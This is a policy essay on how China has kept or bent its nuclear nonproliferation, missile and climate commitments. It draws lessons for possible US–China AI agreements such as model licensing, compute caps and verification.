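Surveys show some of what Chinese citizens expect of their government, but little about what it does after signing an agreement. The longest record of how it acts after signing concerns nuclear weapons and missiles. Since the early 1980s Beijing has made repeated promises about what Chinese companies may sell abroad, and it has kept many of them. It has never accepted a limit on its own nuclear arsenal.

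### Joining a treaty that Mao had denounced

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises the five states that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 as nuclear-armed, and commits every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, so it could have joined as one of the five. Mao's government instead denounced the treaty as a scheme by the United States and the Soviet Union to protect their dominance.

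In the early 1980s, Chinese companies sold nuclear equipment and materials in Latin America, Africa and South Asia without safeguards, the international inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use. Medeiros (2002) describes these sales in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis on two decades of American negotiations with Beijing. China also gave direct and extensive help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

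China joined the NPT in March 1992 as a nuclear-armed member, which allowed it to keep its own weapons. It promised not to help other countries get the bomb, to export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The immediate effect was therefore to restrict exporters, not the army.

No foreign government had threatened sanctions to make China join, but Beijing was isolated after its troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. In mid-1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only one of the five outside it. Premier Li Peng announced China's decision that August while receiving the Japanese prime minister, the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit since the killings. This is the strongest evidence in the record for the view that China signs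 agreements to protect its image. The change has lasted. In May 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *NPT remains cornerstone of international non-proliferation and nuclear disarmament regime* (2026), defended the treaty, which Mao had rejected, as indispensable to the post-war order.

### Promises about missiles

Missiles have caused much more trouble. In 1987 seven Western-aligned governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. China has never been a member. At the time of the agreement, its aerospace companies were selling missiles across the Middle East and South Asia.

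Washington wanted China to follow the regime's guidelines without joining it. In 1991 it imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over missile technology for Pakistan, and it lifted them in 1992 after Beijing promised in writing to observe the guidelines. The two governments then disagreed about what China had promised. The M-11 missile at issue carried about 800 kilograms for just under 300 kilometres, so Chinese officials could argue that it fell below the range limit. American officials replied that it would fly further with a lighter load. In October 1994, after a second round of sanctions, China finally accepted that the limit applied to a missile's "inherent" capability.

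American intelligence reported that Chinese M-11 missiles had reached Pakistan in late 1992, within months of President George H. W. Bush's decision to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. Many analysts suspected that China had sent the missiles in retaliation. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and the United States waived sanctions for past sales. Less than a year later, the United States imposed new sanctions on a Chinese company over exports to Pakistan. China issued its first missile export regulations in August 2002.

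Medeiros calls the chapter on nuclear exports "A Gradual Convergence" and the one on missiles "Constant Bickering." By the early 2000s Chinese companies had largely moved from selling whole missiles to selling parts and materials that also had civilian uses, and to fewer countries, but these sales still helped Pakistan and Iran substantially. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015), a survey for the US Congress, still described the problem more than a decade later and included North Korea among the recipients.

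### Five thousand magnets

The most informative nuclear dispute was over a state-owned Chinese company's sale of about 5,000 ring magnets, in 1994 and 1995, to the Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium for bombs. The magnets hold up the fast-spinning rotors of gas centrifuges, which enrich the uranium. Press reports put the price of the sale at only $70,000.

American intelligence discovered the sale, and the press reported it in February 1996. US law required the government to cut off export financing to a country that knowingly helped others build nuclear weapons, so Washington told its Export-Import Bank to hold back new loans for business with China while the two sides talked. Chinese officials said the leadership had not known about the sale. On 11 May 1996 the foreign ministry said publicly that China would not assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards, and the United States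 decided against sanctions.

China's May 1996 pledge was stricter than the NPT's export rule. The NPT rule covers nuclear material and equipment specially made to process it, which leaves room to argue about whether a magnet counts. Under the pledge, Chinese companies were not to help any facility that inspectors could not access, whatever the item.

It is still uncertain whether the leadership knew about the magnet sale, but its claim of ignorance was plausible. No comprehensive nuclear export law then required Chinese companies to get a licence, and an official in Beijing might well have missed a $70,000 order. China issued regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997 and on dual-use nuclear goods (those with both civilian and military uses) in June 1998. These rules let officials refuse a sale and punish a company that went ahead without permission, and made it harder for Beijing to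 claim ignorance of later sales.

### Giving up Iran

China's promise on Iran went furthest beyond its treaty obligations. Iran belonged to the NPT and accepted safeguards, so China could legally sell it civilian nuclear technology, and had agreed to do so. The United States suspected that Iran wanted a bomb and asked China to stop.

In October 1997, shortly before President Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington, Beijing promised in a confidential letter to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and to end existing cooperation after finishing two small projects. It also dropped plans to build a plant that would convert uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. In return, President Bill Clinton certified China's conduct to Congress. This brought into force the two countries' 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement and opened the way for American companies to sell reactors to China.

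By most accounts China kept this promise, though Iran obtained designs for the conversion plant and built it on its own. Washington had relied mostly on incentives. China wanted reactors, a successful summit and better relations with the United States, and it gave up a modest export market to get them.

### The suppliers' club and Pakistan's reactors

In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. Members agree not to supply reactors to a country outside the five recognised nuclear states unless it puts all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Pakistan does not meet this condition, because its weapons plants are closed to inspectors. By then China had already built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and contracted to build another, and the group let it honour that contract.

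In 2010 China confirmed that it would build two more reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. Chinese officials said the reactors were covered by an agreement with Pakistan that predated China's joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The United States disagreed, but the group works by consensus and cannot punish a member. Washington was also badly placed to object because it had persuaded the group in 2008 to exempt India, which, like Pakistan, had never joined the NPT. China finished both reactors and later built two larger ones near Karachi.

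All these reactors are under safeguards, so they are compatible with the 1996 pledge. The dispute is over the stricter rule China accepted in 2004, which it interpreted generously for an old ally when it faced little pressure.

### How well American pressure explains the exports

Medeiros later turned the thesis into a book. *Reluctant Restraint*, a short summary of the book from the Rising Powers Initiative, repeats the main finding that American diplomacy played a "significant and enduring role" in changing what China did. Medeiros counts as diplomacy economic rewards such as reactor sales and satellite launches, economic penalties such as sanctions, and political rewards and penalties, from presidential summits to ruptures in relations. Some Chinese changes probably would not have happened without American diplomacy, while others were already under way and only went faster. The results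 also depended on how far Chinese officials accepted a particular rule, whether the bureaucracy could carry it out, and what else the leadership wanted from its foreign policy.

The timing supports Medeiros. Washington lifted or waived sanctions when China made its missile promises of 1992, 1994 and 2000, and decided not to impose them when China made the magnet pledge. The Iran promise came just before a summit. Few other governments pushed as hard as Washington, which had imposed sanctions over China's exports six times by 2002. Japan and Kazakhstan criticised China's nuclear tests in the mid-1990s but never imposed sanctions over its exports.

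But the same government used the same tools on missiles with much poorer results, so pressure can't be the whole explanation. Medeiros argues that Chinese officials had accepted the case against spreading nuclear weapons more fully than the case against spreading missiles. That may be right, but it would be circular to infer their acceptance only from their better conduct. A more independent reason is that the rules treated China differently. The NPT, which nearly all states have joined, gives China a privileged position, while the missile regime was a group of mostly rich democracies that wrote its rules without China. Those rules also restricted something China made well and could sell.

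Concern for image therefore helps to explain where American pressure worked, but it explains less of what happened after 1992. China made its biggest nuclear concession, giving up nuclear cooperation with Iran, in a confidential letter to one government. If it had been acting mainly for its image, it would have made that promise publicly and to the United Nations. Medeiros similarly criticizes earlier scholars for relying on explanations that were drawn mainly from China's decision to join the NPT and do not fit its later steps.

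Legitimacy helps explain what China wanted in return for its nonproliferation promises, but not which promises it made or when. Medeiros's account explains both. Hardly any Chinese citizens knew or cared that a state company had sold magnets to a laboratory in Pakistan. The issue therefore had low centrality, in Weiss and Wallace's terms, and Washington could expect concessions on it if it offered something in return. It offered technology, finance and trade, which the Party badly wanted because it relied on growth. But even without a theory of legitimacy, anyone could have guessed in 1996 that the Party would value American loans more than sales of $14 magnets.

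Pakistan is the exception that both explanations account for poorly. China bent its promises furthest for the country that helped it balance India, and neither public approval nor export earnings explain why. Iran mattered less to China's security and was easier to give up. Security interests, the core of the third view, best explain the contrast.

Downs and colleagues call a commitment deep if it departs from what a state would have done anyway. China's nuclear exports changed greatly from the early 1980s to the early 2000s, by which time they were few, mostly dual-use and under safeguards. Some of this change would have come without American pressure, because China was also becoming richer, gaining arms control specialists and finding better things to sell. The sacrifice was modest for the state as a whole and fell on a few companies.

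Medeiros also warns that, because China made so many of its promises in bargains with Washington, Chinese officials came to see some of them as political commitments that depended on the overall relationship. They became less cooperative when American policy threatened something they considered vital. Around 2000 that threat was missile defence, which Medeiros (2001) called a central dispute between the two countries because it might stop the few Chinese missiles that survived an American attack.

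### Why Beijing says the smaller arsenal should not go first

China has, however, refused to join talks on limiting its own nuclear weapons. Trump has wanted three-way talks with China and Russia on nuclear limits since his first term. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, replied that China would gladly join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. By November 2025, China's official position was that asking it to join was "unfair, unreasonable, and unfeasible" (CCTV+, *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Arms Talk*, 2025).

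*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, gives the fullest statement of the reasoning. It says that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm and should make drastic cuts, while China keeps only the minimum it needs and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It also says that China should decide for itself how much to reveal, based on its own security, and that openness about intentions currently matters more than openness about numbers.

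There is a serious military argument behind this. A country that promises not to strike first needs enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate. Suppose a small power has 100 missiles and a large one has 1,000. An attacker who knows where they all are aims two warheads at each missile, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. The share that survives is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

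An invented example shows why a country with a small arsenal loses more by disclosing it. Suppose a small power has 100 missiles, a large power has 1,000, and an attack destroys 96% of the missiles whose locations the attacker knows. If all the locations are known, the small power has 4 missiles left and the large power has 40. If the attacker's missile defences can stop 10, the small power can no longer retaliate, but the large one still has 30 missiles that can get through. If the small power hides half its missiles, however, 52 survive the attack. The large power also has further protection, because attacking its 1,000 missiles would take 2,000 warheads.

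The argument has become weaker as the arsenal has grown. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, compares the white paper with the Pentagon's latest estimates, in which China has a stockpile in the low 600s that may reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, and has missiles in about 100 silos in new fields in the northwest. The white paper acknowledges none of this. Outside analysts found the silo fields in 2021 using commercial satellite images, so leaving them out conceals less than leaving out mobile launchers would, although outsiders still can't see which silos are loaded. A "minimum level" without a number is also compatible with an arsenal of almost any size.

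Beijing's condition for joining talks has changed too. In 1982 it said that the two superpowers should first stop testing and producing nuclear weapons and halve their arsenals. After the Cold War they cut their arsenals by much more than half, but by then China was asking for "drastic" reductions without giving a figure. A sceptic will conclude that no American cut would ever be enough. In February 2026 Ambassador Shen Jian in turn accused Washington of using talk of a Chinese build-up to shift its own responsibility to disarm (Fortune, 2026).

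Britain and France, both democracies with small arsenals, also kept their weapons out of the American-Soviet negotiations, for reasons similar to China's. One-party rule is therefore not necessary to explain China's refusal to accept limits. But for many years Britain and France published a ceiling or total for their warheads, which China has never done. The Party's habits of secrecy may explain this difference, though Britain and France also had the United States to protect them if they revealed too much.

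### One meeting, then Taiwan

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss arms control and nonproliferation. The Americans suggested ways to reduce risks and asked for another meeting. By the following summer, they had complained publicly that China had declined to meet again and had given no substantive answer.

Asked about the complaint on 17 July 2024, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the "political atmosphere" and that China would hold off on a new round of talks. He said talks could continue if the United States respected China's core interests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

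The link with Taiwan is some evidence for legitimacy theory, because Taiwan is as central to the Party's story about itself as any issue, and the leadership stopped talks on another subject over it. The evidence is weaker because Beijing does not seem to have wanted the talks much. The Americans were already complaining of Chinese reluctance when Lin cited the arms sales to Taiwan, and Beijing kept other contacts with Washington going that summer, including military ones, despite the same sales. Chinese officials may sincerely have resented the sales and also found them convenient.

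### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its limits. The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). Beijing expressed regret at the treaty's end and again refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" (Prothom Alo, *China rejected calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses*).

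The United States and China continued quieter contacts. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American officials told reporters in September they had been discussing China's arsenal with Beijing. It also describes an American allegation that China held a small nuclear test in 2020. CNN then reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, which senior Chinese officials denied. On 16 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated that it would be unfair, unreasonable and impossible for China to join disarmament talks, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

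A month later Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. In their joint statement, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no limits and no date. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin told journalists afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

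Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, considers the outcome useful but far from sufficient (*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). The five recognised nuclear powers have held a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, and their 2022 joint statement went further than this outcome by expressing a wish for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. China's gain in status is clearer. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) presented Xi as the chairman of a historic meeting of great powers with special responsibilities. Holders of the second view would say that China gained much prestige for a promise that requires little of it, and on the published text they are right.

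Two details point the other way. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the meeting left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump also told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. Xi may have left out the condition only to be polite to his guests, and no Chinese source has confirmed Trump's account. If Trump's account is true, Beijing is again naming a number, which gives American negotiators something specific to bargain over for the first time in decades.

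### Which precedent fits AI

China's nuclear record supports different conclusions about promises that cover what it exports and promises that cover what it builds. An AI promise similar to the export promises might be that no Chinese company will release a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. In both cases, the danger lies in what other people would do with the product. Beijing could enforce the AI promise through licensing, as it did with nuclear goods after 1997.

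Some of the conditions that made those promises possible are weaker today. The United States again has something China wants, advanced chips, but China depends less on American goodwill than it did in 1997. China would also have to give up more, because ring magnets were a trivial business and freely downloadable models are one of its main ways of winning users abroad. If a company published its model, a violation would be easier to detect than magnet sales were, because anyone could download and test the model. If the company passed a copy privately to a foreign army, detecting it would be much harder than detecting magnet sales.

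China's nuclear arsenal is the closer precedent for a compute cap, because a cap would limit what China builds. China has less computing power than the United States, just as it has fewer warheads, so Chinese officials can make the same argument that the stronger side should restrain itself first. They would also have a similar reason to avoid disclosure. Accurate figures on how many AI chips China has, and how well the Chinese-made ones perform, would show Washington where its export controls are working and where to tighten them.

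It might seem that a generous cap would get round this, since it would bind the Americans first. The nuclear case is discouraging. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by Prothom Alo, estimates that China has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023. At that rate, New START's ceiling of 1,550 would not have constrained it for more than nine years:

(1,550 − 600) ÷ 100 = 9.5

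The real margin would have been wider, because the treaty counted only deployed warheads and China is believed to keep many in storage. China still refused to talk. It therefore seems to object less to the number than to having its warheads counted and to accepting a ceiling before it has decided how many it needs. However, Washington never publicly offered China an equal ceiling, so Beijing has not had to reject one.

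China could be more willing to negotiate limits on AI than on nuclear weapons, because its best models perform nearly as well as the best American ones, while the American nuclear stockpile is several times the size of China's. The Soviet Union accepted its first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States. Chinese leaders may already feel strong enough to negotiate if they judge their position by the quality of their models, but they will probably want to wait if they judge it by chips.

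Negotiators could make two offers to test whether China would treat AI commitments as it has treated warhead limits or as it has treated export controls. The first would be a cap well above what either country now uses, checked only by satellite so that China would have to disclose almost nothing. If Beijing refused even to discuss it, that would match its behavior on warheads. The second would be a specific relaxation of chip controls in return for a licensing rule on models that fail an agreed biological weapons test. If China accepted, wrote the rule into law and then blocked the release of a popular Chinese model, the export precedent would hold. A promise without a law would look more like the missile pledges of the early 1990s.

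The next large American arms sale to Taiwan will be a natural test of how much Beijing values the new AI dialogue and the incident channel. If Beijing suspends the dialogue in response but keeps answering the incident channel, that will show it values the channel more.

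## Climate pledges: modest targets, mixed delivery and disputed measurement

China has set itself numerical climate targets that affect its whole economy, although it refuses to discuss a number for its nuclear weapons. Until 2025 the main targets were for carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide (CO2) emitted per unit of economic output. A government that relies on growth has reason to prefer this measure, because emissions can keep rising as long as the economy grows faster.

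Beijing announced its first carbon-intensity target shortly before the December 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen. A month after the conference, it submitted the target to the UN in a letter quoted by Third World Network, a group that follows UN negotiations. Beijing described the target as an "autonomous" domestic action that it would "endeavour" to carry out.

### Targets and results

Dialogue Earth's *Will China fulfil its key climate pledge?* reports that China comfortably beat its 2009 target but then fell far behind the next one, an 18 per cent cut in carbon intensity between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 Xi added the goals of peaking CO2 emissions before 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality before 2060, which Xinhua's *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030* (2026) restates. In September 2025 he promised for the first time to cut total greenhouse gas emissions. Carbon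 Brief's *Q&A* (2025) calls this the first Chinese pledge to put firm constraints on emissions.

China's result for 2025 depends on the measure used (Myllyvirta, 2026, *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*). *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) gives the newest estimate of total emissions. In a written answer to questions from other governments, China reports that it passed its 2030 goal for wind and solar power years early (UNFCCC, 2026, *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress*).

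| Goal | Base year | Target | Result so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity by 2020 | 2005 | 40–45% lower | 48.4% lower | Dialogue Earth |
| Carbon intensity by 2025 | 2020 | 18% lower | 17.7% lower officially, 12.4% on the earlier measure | Myllyvirta |
| Carbon intensity by 2030 | 2005 | More than 65% lower | Open, and dependent on the measure | Myllyvirta |
| Wind and solar capacity by 2030 | None | 1,200 gigawatts | 1,840 gigawatts by the end of 2025 | UNFCCC |
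| CO2 peak | None | Before 2030 | Flat or falling since March 2024; down 0.5% in January–September 2026 | Myllyvirta |
| Carbon neutrality | None | Before 2060 | Too early to judge | Xinhua |
| All greenhouse gases by 2035 | Peak year, not yet known | 7–10% lower | Too early to judge | Carbon Brief |

The year 2024 illustrates how intensity can fall while emissions rise. Emissions equal economic output multiplied by carbon intensity. That year the economy grew by 5 per cent and intensity fell by 3.4 per cent, so emissions changed by a factor of:

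1.05 × (1 − 0.034) = 1.014

China therefore reported progress on its main climate measure in a year when its emissions grew by about 1.4 per cent.

Emissions have since begun to fall, and China may have passed its emissions peak well before the deadline. Emissions in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.1 per cent lower than a year earlier. Myllyvirta attributes this partly to clean power, which grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand, and to electric vehicles, which made up 67 per cent of car sales in September. But the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz also reduced oil use, and the construction slump reduced steel and cement output. Beijing did not plan either of these, and China is still building coal power stations at close to a record rate.

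### How the targets reach a county

Beijing writes national targets into its five-year plans and divides them among the provinces, which pass them on to cities and counties. The 2006–10 plan set a target of cutting energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, by 20 per cent. The next plan added the first carbon-intensity target, a 17 per cent cut (Center for Global Sustainability 2026). In 2007 the State Council made the energy target part of officials' performance reviews and attached a "one-vote veto", under which officials who missed the target could be denied promotion even if they performed well otherwise.

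Progress slipped in early 2010, months before the deadline, and local governments responded by cutting off electricity to factories. In Anping, a county in Hebei province, the power cuts also affected homes, traffic lights and a hospital. Some factories kept running on diesel generators, which contributed to a diesel shortage. China's official reduction for the period was 19.1 per cent, just short of the target.

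Something similar happened in 2021. That August the central planning agency named nine provinces where energy intensity had risen, and several of them rationed power to industry. Cuts spread to about 20 provinces in September, though a coal shortage caused many of them. Coal prices had soared while the state held electricity prices down, so power companies lost money by generating. Enforcing the energy target now threatened growth and order, and after homes in the northeast lost power without warning, Beijing ordered coal mines to produce more. It also weakened the energy controls that had given local governments a strong reason to limit heavy industry. Dialogue Earth considers the weaker controls one cause of the poor results that followed.

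Pressure on officials also encourages false reporting. An official can improve an intensity figure by underreporting coal use or overstating output. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had faked their fiscal figures for years. In 2022 the environment ministry accused four consultancies of helping companies in the national carbon market falsify emissions data, for example by altering tests of their coal. The ministry's exposure of the fraud suggests that Beijing wants accurate data from companies, but it may still unknowingly pass false data on to other countries.

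### Coal revised upwards, carbon revised downwards

The largest known error in China's figures was an undercount of coal use. In 2015 the statistics bureau published revised data, based on a national economic census, that raised coal use for years going back to 2000, by as much as 17 per cent in some years and by about 600 million tonnes for 2012. The census had picked up coal that the regular surveys missed, much of it in small factories. The provinces' own figures for 2010 had already implied about 1.4 billion tonnes more CO2 than the national ones. The revision raised estimated emissions proportionally less than coal use, because much of the extra coal was of poor quality.

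This revision made China look worse in the year of the Paris climate conference, so it is better evidence of weak statistics than of a cover-up by the leadership. It also shows that an honest mistake can be large enough to give anyone checking China's emissions against its national coal figures the wrong answer for more than a decade.

The 2026 revision to the measure of carbon intensity made China's progress look better. The old measure counted CO2 from fossil fuels, including those used as raw materials for chemicals, but not from industrial processes such as making cement. By that measure, the annual figures add up to a cut of 12.4 per cent between 2020 and 2025. In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, admitted that meeting the targets had become "more challenging". Six months later the new five-year plan reported a cut of 17.7 per cent under the revised measure.

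Myllyvirta calculates that the two figures differ by 730 million tonnes of CO2 a year, about as much as Germany emits. Cement production fell by 30 per cent over the period, and some of the carbon in raw materials stays in plastics instead of reaching the air, so a measure that includes both would show faster progress. These two factors and some smaller changes explain about half of the difference, but there is no public explanation for the remaining 380 million tonnes.

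In Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, three specialists at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress reply that the new measure brings polluting industrial processes under a binding target, and that China's international pledge for 2030 will be judged by its national greenhouse gas inventories, not the annual statistics. Both points are reasonable. However, the specialists estimate that carbon intensity fell by 13 to 15 per cent on the old measure, so even by their estimate China missed the target Beijing originally set.

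China's explanation has added to the confusion. When Canada asked for details of the new method, China listed the production of ammonia, methanol, ethylene and several metals among the processes it now covers, but not cement, which both sides in the dispute assume is included. If the list is complete, falling cement output can't explain any of the improvement, and the unexplained gap grows by about 300 million tonnes.

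The choice of measure has a large effect on the 2030 pledge. Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* estimates that China would need to cut intensity by about 23 per cent in five years. If the official 17.7 per cent replaces the old figure for 2020–25, the requirement drops to roughly 18 per cent:

1 − 0.35 ÷ (0.516 × 0.823) = 0.176

Here 0.35 is the intensity that the pledge allows in 2030 as a share of the 2005 level, 0.516 is the share that remained in 2020, and 0.823 is the factor by which intensity has officially changed since then. The new five-year plan sets a target of a 17 per cent cut, which would fall far short of the pledge on the old measure but almost meet it on the new one. The calculation is rough because the 2020 figure uses the old measure, and it would not apply if China judged the pledge by its inventories.

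### From Copenhagen to Paris

The argument over who may check China's emissions was already under way at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. Negotiators call such checking MRV, for measurement, reporting and verification. A few days before the conference ended, Broder and Kanter (2009) reported that China was refusing any kind of international monitoring, while the United States said it could not support a deal without strict verification. President Barack Obama told the leaders at the conference that the checks "need not be intrusive, or infringe upon sovereignty". Cooper and Broder (2009), in *Obama Presses China for Accountability on Climate*, took this as a direct answer to Chinese concerns.

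China was also protecting its growth. It opposed a global goal of halving emissions from their 1990 level by 2050, even though rich countries would have made the deepest cuts. Cao's *When China said “no”* reports that Lü Xuedu, a Chinese delegate, put half of the 1990 total at 10.5 billion tonnes and thought China alone might eventually need to emit more than that. China's CO2 emissions reached 11.6 billion tonnes in 2021.

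Premier Wen Jiabao settled the dispute on the last night, in a meeting with Obama and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Brookings' *Climate Change and China’s Global Responsibilities* reports that Wen accepted wording that allowed some international checking, although senior members of the Chinese delegation openly objected. One of them shouted and wagged a finger at Obama, and Wen told the interpreter not to translate. Wen may have exceeded his instructions, or the officials may have objected to protect themselves from criticism in Beijing.

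Under the compromise, developing countries would verify their own climate measures and report on them every two years. Other countries could then examine the reports through "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that would ensure respect for national sovereignty. Only measures that received foreign support would face full international verification (Bodansky 2010, *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*).

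The resulting system was gentle. China sent its first report in January 2017, and foreign experts analysed it in Bonn that May. They could ask how Beijing had calculated a number. But under the rules, they had to do their analysis "without engaging in a discussion on the appropriateness of the actions", according to their UNFCCC summary, which they finalised in consultation with China.

The 2015 Paris Agreement put all countries into one reporting system, which it describes as "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". The detailed rules in UNFCCC (2018) still allow exceptions for developing countries that need them because of limited capacity. IDDRI, a French policy institute, points out that each country decides for itself whether it qualifies, but must state which exceptions it uses and explain why.

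China uses several of the reporting flexibilities that the Paris Agreement gives developing countries. Its inventories run three years behind instead of two and do not cover every year since 1990, and it publishes no emissions projections. Beijing says it lacks the data and methods. The coal revision makes that believable for older statistics, but it is harder to accept that China cannot project its emissions, since its planners set targets for them.

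In September 2025, seven foreign experts reviewed China's first report under the Paris rules. Gao, Ma and colleagues say in *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review* that China received more than 80 questions. The rules normally require reviewers to visit the country for its first report, but China used an exception that let them review documents remotely. Even on a visit, they would have met officials rather than taken measurements at power stations. Outsiders have sometimes measured Chinese pollution independently, including emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 and air quality at American diplomatic posts, but never as part of these climate reviews.

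Over sixteen years, China went from rejecting all international monitoring to answering detailed questions from foreign experts. It also helped write the rules. Gao Xiang, a Chinese researcher, co-facilitated the technical talks on them between 2016 and 2018, according to Third World Network. China's team for the 2024 report drew on 32 ministries and departments and more than 300 experts. Johnston found a similar growth of specialist staff in arms control.

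### Why China acted

Air pollution gave the Party a domestic reason to burn less coal. Smog is visible, and Alkon and Wang found that it lowered support for the government in Beijing. After severe smog in early 2013, the State Council ordered cuts in coal use around the largest cities. The average concentration of fine particles in Beijing's air fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to about 30 in 2024. Some of the measures also reduced CO2 emissions, but others did not. Chimney filters remove soot but not CO2, and supplying a city with gas made from coal at a distant plant can clean the city's air while raising total CO2 emissions.

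China also had an industrial reason to act on climate. It dominates the manufacture of solar panels and batteries, so a faster move away from fossil fuels increases its companies' sales. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 29 October 2026* (2026) reports that this year's clean-technology exports will cut emissions in the rest of the world by 2 per cent. E&E News' *China puts clean energy at the center of its carbon-cutting agenda* concludes from the new five-year plan that Beijing is relying more on building clean energy than on cutting emissions. Climate action has therefore served performance legitimacy mostly through benefits other than limiting warming.

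This only partly supports the first view. Fear of harm led to action, but mainly on smog, which is local, visible and easy to blame on officials. Warming, which is gradual and also depends on other countries' emissions, seems to have prompted less action from Beijing.

The second view explains the years after 2020 better, because Beijing let its climate target slip when the target conflicted with its way of supporting growth. According to Dialogue Earth, the government's pandemic stimulus favoured manufacturing, including energy-intensive industries such as steel. Emissions were stable from 2015 to 2019, then grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year between 2020 and 2024.

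Gases other than CO2 provide another test, because cutting them brings China little export business. Figures from Gao and colleagues imply that these gases, mainly methane, were equivalent to about 2.9 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2021. The plan Xinhua describes would create the capacity to cut 30 million tonnes by 2030, about 1 per cent of the 2021 total. Poor measurement of methane may explain some of the caution, but the plan is much less ambitious than China's efforts on solar power.

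Outside pressure, which the third view emphasises, had its clearest effect at Copenhagen. China had hoped to avoid blame if the conference failed, but small island states joined in criticising it, and Wen then gave way on verification. Pressure from Washington explains the later targets less convincingly. Xi announced the neutrality goal in September 2020, when Trump was taking the United States out of the Paris Agreement, and the 2035 target after Trump had ordered a second withdrawal. Status may have mattered both times, since China could present itself as the responsible power.

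### Does Beijing under-promise and over-deliver?

Bland, a climate specialist at the Asia Society, used the phrase "pledging less, delivering more" about the 2035 target, and many analysts describe China's climate record in this way. The 2020 intensity target and the early success with wind and solar both fit this description, and the 2035 target may too. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) projects that China's emissions will fall by 4 to 24 per cent between 2025 and 2035 under existing policies, so China could meet a 7–10 per cent target without further action.

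The 2025 target is a serious exception because it concerned China's main climate measure. Beijing fell short by about a third on the old measure and then changed the measure. China carries out its international pledge through domestic targets, and the government chose the kind of stimulus it used in the pandemic. Both facts weaken the replies open to supporters of the claim, that the target was domestic and that the pandemic was exceptional. The claim holds for things that China wants to build and sell, but not for Chinese promises in general. Meeting easy targets is also little evidence that China would keep deep commitments.

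### Restraint without an industry behind it

Chinese companies could sell solar panels, and citizens noticed cleaner air. A compute cap would bring no comparable sales and no improvement that citizens would notice. China's climate policy therefore gives little reason to expect it to exceed a promise of restraint in AI, but more reason to expect effort on safety tools that companies could sell, such as model-testing services or devices that monitor chips.

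China might also prefer to state an AI promise as a ratio. Suppose it agreed to reduce the share of new models that companies release without safety tests from 20 to 15 per cent. If the number of new models rose from 100 to 200, China could keep its promise even though the number of untested models rose from 20 to 30.

Negotiators would need to define what counts toward a compute cap as carefully as they set the cap itself. Otherwise, a government could stay under the cap by no longer counting the computation that developers use to generate training data, or to improve a model after its main training run. Negotiators could guard against this by writing the formula into the agreement and requiring both sides to recalculate earlier years whenever they change it. They should also ask for the underlying numbers. Myllyvirta could detect the change in carbon intensity because China publishes its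 fuel use and industrial output, but nobody outside China has equally good figures for its AI chips.

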